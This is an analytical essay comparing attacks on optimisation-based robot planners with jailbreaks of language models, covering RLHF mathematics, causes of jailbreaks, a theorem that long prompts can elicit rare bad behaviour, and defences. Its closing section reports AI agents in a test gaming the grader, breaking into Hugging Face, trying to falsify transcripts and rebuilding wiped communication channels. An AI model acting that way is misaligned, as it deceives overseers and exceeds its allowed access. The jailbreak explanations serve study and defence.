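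The proposed answer for human behaviour is more convincing. Instead of predicting what a person will do, the world model can specify a set of possible actions, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, a car has to stay out of a circle with a radius of three metres after one second and nine metres after three. This covers a hostile pedestrian as well as a careless one, because the proof makes no assumption about motives. The disadvantage is excessive caution, since on a narrow street the circles may leave the car with no permissible plan.

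An attacker can also use methods that the model does not describe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They suggest extending the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, and using devices guaranteed to reveal tampering. That would close some gaps, but an attacker could still deceive a camera that works as specified by placing a screen with misleading images in front of it.

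#### Can anyone specify harm?

The specification may be even harder to get right than the world model. A precise rule against harmful advice, for example, would need a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target. Learning the specification from human behaviour or preferences does not solve the problem of getting it right, because several specifications may fit even unlimited data equally well.

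Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this problem is not unique to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI systems to help by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. A limit on distance meets this requirement, but an instruction to make people as safe as possible does not.

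Designers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave without specifying every part. Nobody can write down what it means for a network to recognise pedestrians correctly in every image, but "the car does not hit anybody" is a usable rule for the car as a whole. Proving that the car follows this rule still requires assumptions about how badly the network can fail, and under attack those assumptions have to cover the worst images an attacker could produce. Proofs are more feasible for narrower tasks, such as ensuring that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

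## How these attacks compare with jailbreaking language models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The mathematics of safety training only partly supports the claim, made in the February 2026 post attributed to LeCun, that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives.

### The objective behind a tuned model

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then usually adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network learns which of two responses people prefer and scores new responses accordingly. That score is the reward *r*. Training looks for the model π that maximises

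$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π₀ the base model and *D* the KL divergence between the two models. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

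$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

which is largest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to comply with a harmful request or refuse it, complying earns 5 less reward than refusing, and β is 1. The odds of complying then fall to *e*⁻⁵, about 1 to 148. Without the KL term, the optimal model would put all probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a failure because a language model needs to produce varied and fluent output. A planner, however, is supposed to choose the single best plan.

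Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

A tuned model therefore has a fixed objective, but the optimisation happens during training. Developers could delete the reward network afterwards without changing the model's responses. A planner, by contrast, computes its cost for every candidate plan. A tuned language model resembles the "Mode-1" policy in LeCun's 2022 architecture, which imitates optimised plans without evaluating a cost. LeCun's claim is wrong if it means that no objective shaped the response, though it is true that nothing in the model checks a response against an objective at run time.

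Some language systems also optimise at run time. In best-of-N selection, a model writes *N* responses and a scoring network picks one, much like a single round of a sampling planner. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N selection comes close to the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two aims. In the example above, suppose a new wording makes the base model 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse. The penalty for complying is unchanged, but it now reduces the odds only to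 1,000 to 148, so the model complies 87% of the time.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Base training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests, drawn from or modelled on the developers' own safety tests, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude resisted every attack of one popular kind, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training did not protect it from other kinds.

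Further tests support both explanations. Two attacks designed to create a conflict between objectives worked on 22% and 25% of the requests to GPT-4, while versions without the conflict worked on 6% and 0%. GPT-4 also complied with 34% of requests in one unusual format that the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand, so greater capability can create new weaknesses. These models are now old, and Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only indirectly because the developers had not published how they trained the models.

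LeCun's explanation resembles mismatched generalisation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that training covers a tiny share of all possible prompts, and that a prompt unlike any used in training can break the system.

### How far the causes apply to planners

Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives closely resemble attacks that outweigh a planner's penalty. The robot in the narrow corridor drove up to a person because a distant goal made progress worth more than the penalty for getting too close. In both cases the system adds a safety term to another term, and the attacker makes the other term larger.

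The remedies differ, however. A planner's designers can replace the penalty with a hard limit, but a language model's developers cannot do this inside the model, because training has blended both terms into the same weights. Wei and colleagues also point out that the training objective of InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewarded staying close to the base model. They conclude that the conflict is built into this kind of training and that making models larger will not remove it.

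Mismatched generalisation resembles a learned guardrail that fails on unfamiliar scenes, but the match is looser. A jailbroken model interprets the request correctly and often carries it out competently, whereas an unfamiliar image tends to make the planner itself worse. For example, the red block that AdaJEPA had not seen in training made the planner fail at its task rather than do something harmful. The closer equivalent is a planner that models a new scene well enough to act in it, with a guardrail that does not detect the danger there.

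Wei and colleagues' proposed remedy, safety-capability parity, would also suit such a planner. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter cannot detect a threat that only the model can interpret. A planner's guardrail would likewise have to detect danger in every scene where the planner can act effectively. A cap on motor speed avoids this requirement because it applies whether or not danger is detected.

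Lying to a language model about the circumstances of a request is also roughly comparable to hiding a pedestrian from a car. The same security advice can help a computer system's owner or an intruder. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, argues that a system cannot judge who is asking from the prompt alone, because the prompt may itself be the attack. He suggests using outside evidence such as a verified identity, which serves a similar purpose to a second sensor on a robot.

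### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare does not protect a model against prompts that bring it out. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ a well-behaved one and α the weight of the first. They score the behaviour of each sentence from −1 to +1. The theorem assumes that:

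- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The average score of *P*₋ is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt.
- Each additional sentence drawn from *P*₋ favours *P*₋ over *P*₊ by more than *d* on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio.

For any ε above zero, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

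The proof works like Bayesian updating. The prompt consists of text typical of *P*₋, and each sentence raises the odds that the rest of the text comes from *P*₋. These odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so a long enough prompt makes *P*₋ the likely source however small its starting weight, as long as that weight is above zero.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and *d* at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 20, *d* is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 4.7 sentences. Making the ill-behaved component 1,000 times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, as does choosing the best of 1,000 responses.

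A fixed introductory prompt that encourages good behaviour also helps, but the attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to that of the introductory prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for *P*₊, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for *P*₋. The original model took on the bad behaviour after about three sentences of the copy's text, roughly as the theory predicted. However, the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are much less serious than the harms developers worry about most. The experiment also does not show that real models are mixtures of this kind, because nobody can extract a model's true components. The assumption that *P*₋ behaves badly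 after any prompt is particularly strong, because it rules out a component that a prompt could improve.

Korbak and colleagues' formula supports the assumption that α is positive. An exponential is never zero, so any response that was possible under the base model remains possible at the optimum. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this kind of training support-preserving. This property alone does not make a model dangerous, since a harmful response might occur only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Wolf and colleagues show how a prompt could make such a response common.

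### Whether planners have an equivalent

A jailbreak prompt can raise a language model's small probability of producing harmful output. A planner that always returns the best-scoring plan has no such probability to raise, because it either always chooses the harmful plan for a given input or never does. The closest equivalent to a jailbreak is therefore an input that makes the harmful plan score best.

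With a finite penalty, such an input may be easy to find. The robot with a penalty of λ per metre for overstepping a limit stopped at the limit for any goal up to λ/2 metres beyond it. If the penalty is ten times as large, the attacker has to set the goal ten times as far beyond the limit. Similarly, if tuning the language model lowers the reward of everything *P*₋ produces by Δ, then α is multiplied by roughly *e*^(−Δ/β), so the required prompt grows about in proportion to Δ. In practice, an attacker can easily add ten sentences to a prompt, but a goal half a kilometre away may be outside the building and easy for the robot's owner to reject.

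To get past a hard constraint, the attacker has to falsify the evidence instead. An attacker with complete control of the only camera can defeat any guardrail that relies on it, for example by showing a recording of an empty road. This attack doesn't depend on any of Wolf and colleagues' assumptions. Whether an attacker limited to small pixel changes can succeed depends on the encoder, and no general theorem settles the question.

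Language models can have hard constraints too. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,b(y),$$

where *b* is 0 for forbidden text and 1 for everything else. Forbidden text then has a probability of exactly zero, so no prompt can bring it out. Training can only approximate this distribution, but a program that discards every forbidden response at run time can achieve it.

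How reliably a system can prevent a harm depends more on whether somebody can state the harm precisely than on whether the system is a planner or a language model. A program can reliably check text for words on a list, but not for advice that would help a criminal. Similarly, a planner can enforce a speed limit much more reliably than a rule against frightening a child.

### The main differences

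| | Language model | Optimisation-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Input channel | Text, including documents the model reads | Goals, sensor readings and physical surroundings |
| Attacker's search space | Any text that fits in the input | Small image changes, goals or arrangements of objects |
| When safety is checked | Mostly shaped in training; separate filters may check at run time | At run time, for each predicted plan |
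| Separate testing of parts | Filters can be tested alone; safety and capability share weights | Cost, world model and solver can be tested separately, though several parts may share an encoder |
| What has been demonstrated | Harmful answers from commercial models through ordinary use | Degradation and redirection, mostly in simulation; collisions where safety was a penalty or a learned score |

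Planners have an advantage because their parts can be tested separately. Jia and colleagues could tell whether a failed plan came from the search or the scoring, whereas Wei and colleagues had to infer the cause of a jailbreak from the model's responses. But parts that pass their own tests can still fail together, for example when the solver finds the few plans that the world model gets wrong.

The last row reflects where people have looked more than which system is safer. Anyone with an internet connection can try to jailbreak a commercial chatbot, while the JEPA planners tested so far are research systems without guardrails.

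The search spaces also affect how often an attacker can try. Goertzel argues that developers should measure security against whole campaigns instead of single prompts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{3{,}000} \approx 95\%.$$

Someone attacking a chatbot can make 3,000 attempts in an automated run. Someone who repeatedly puts strange objects in front of a robot is much more likely to be noticed. An attacker who has a copy of the robot's planner can practise on that instead, as KataGo's attackers did with a copy of KataGo.

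### How robust language models are now

Language models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2026. According to Goertzel, the US government told Anthropic it could reopen access to its Fable model if it made the model impossible to jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that perfect resistance does not exist. Goertzel agrees, and says the realistic aim is to make the risk as low as possible and keep it low as attackers adapt.

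Dutt and colleagues tested several recent models with added safety filters. Giving the filters more attempts to find a safe response reduced the rate of harmful output at first, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a lower limit on harm, because the researchers identified harmful output by keywords. A keyword can appear in a harmless refusal, and harmful text may contain none of the keywords, so some of the remaining measured harm may be error.

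### Robots directed by language models

Many robots use a language model to interpret instructions or choose actions, so a jailbreak can have physical consequences. The survey of embodied AI by Li and colleagues lists jailbreaks among the main attacks on robot planning, alongside adversarial perturbations and backdoors. A jailbreak can bypass a robot's safety constraints or make it adopt an unsafe goal. The survey also warns about robots that store their experiences, because an attacker who corrupts that memory can repeatedly cause unsafe behaviour.

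The damage from a jailbreak depends on what the language model controls. If the model sends commands directly to the motors, there may be nothing to stop a dangerous movement after a successful jailbreak. If it only sets the goal or cost for a separate planner, designers can prevent it from changing the guardrails. A jailbreak then has the same effect as giving the planner a harmful goal, such as blocking a fire exit in the earlier example.

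Goertzel proposes a similar division for text and software. A language model would generate an answer, and separate programs would analyse what it could be used for before releasing it. Any of these programs could block the answer, but none could approve it alone, and anything they could not analyse would count as a risk. Goertzel, who is developing a reasoning system that could do this work, expects the approach to suit software better than biology, because a program can run code in isolation to see what it does, and people can repair a hacked system but cannot recall a released pathogen.

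LeCun told Fridman about another hybrid, in which a trained network would score how well a possible answer fits the prompt, and the system would search for the answer with the best score before turning it into words. It would search among abstract representations of answers, much as a JEPA planner searches in latent space. This would add run-time optimisation to a chatbot, but LeCun's explanation of jailbreaks also applies to the scoring network, because its training would cover only a tiny share of possible prompts and the attacker would still write the prompt.

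### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No outsider had attacked or redirected them. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity test in which 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed.

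The agents worked out how the test generated the correct answers, so they could produce them themselves. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and penalise this as cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and to falsify the transcripts. Social Europe reports that no such scorer existed.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. Social Europe reports that the agents had already found ways to communicate and break out while solving earlier training tasks. OpenAI wiped their communication channels before the test, but the agents rebuilt them. This fits Korbak and colleagues' view that rewards given during training continue to shape behaviour afterwards. A minority of the agents declined to take part, calling the attack unethical and outside their task, so training had not led all of them to respond in the same way.

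LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Social Europe likewise argues that the agents had no goals of their own and that the people who set their tasks are responsible.

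LeCun is right that the incident can be explained without agents having a secret agenda. But "exactly" goes too far, because the agents broke the test's instructions and tried to hide it. They pursued a high score, which was only a proxy for what OpenAI wanted to measure. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no objectives, because it relies on the agents pursuing one very persistently.

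A sandbox is a hard constraint on what agents can do, and these agents found actions that theirs failed to block. One of LeCun's planners, given the same task and a similar gap in its guardrails, would also choose a forbidden action if that action had the lowest predicted cost.
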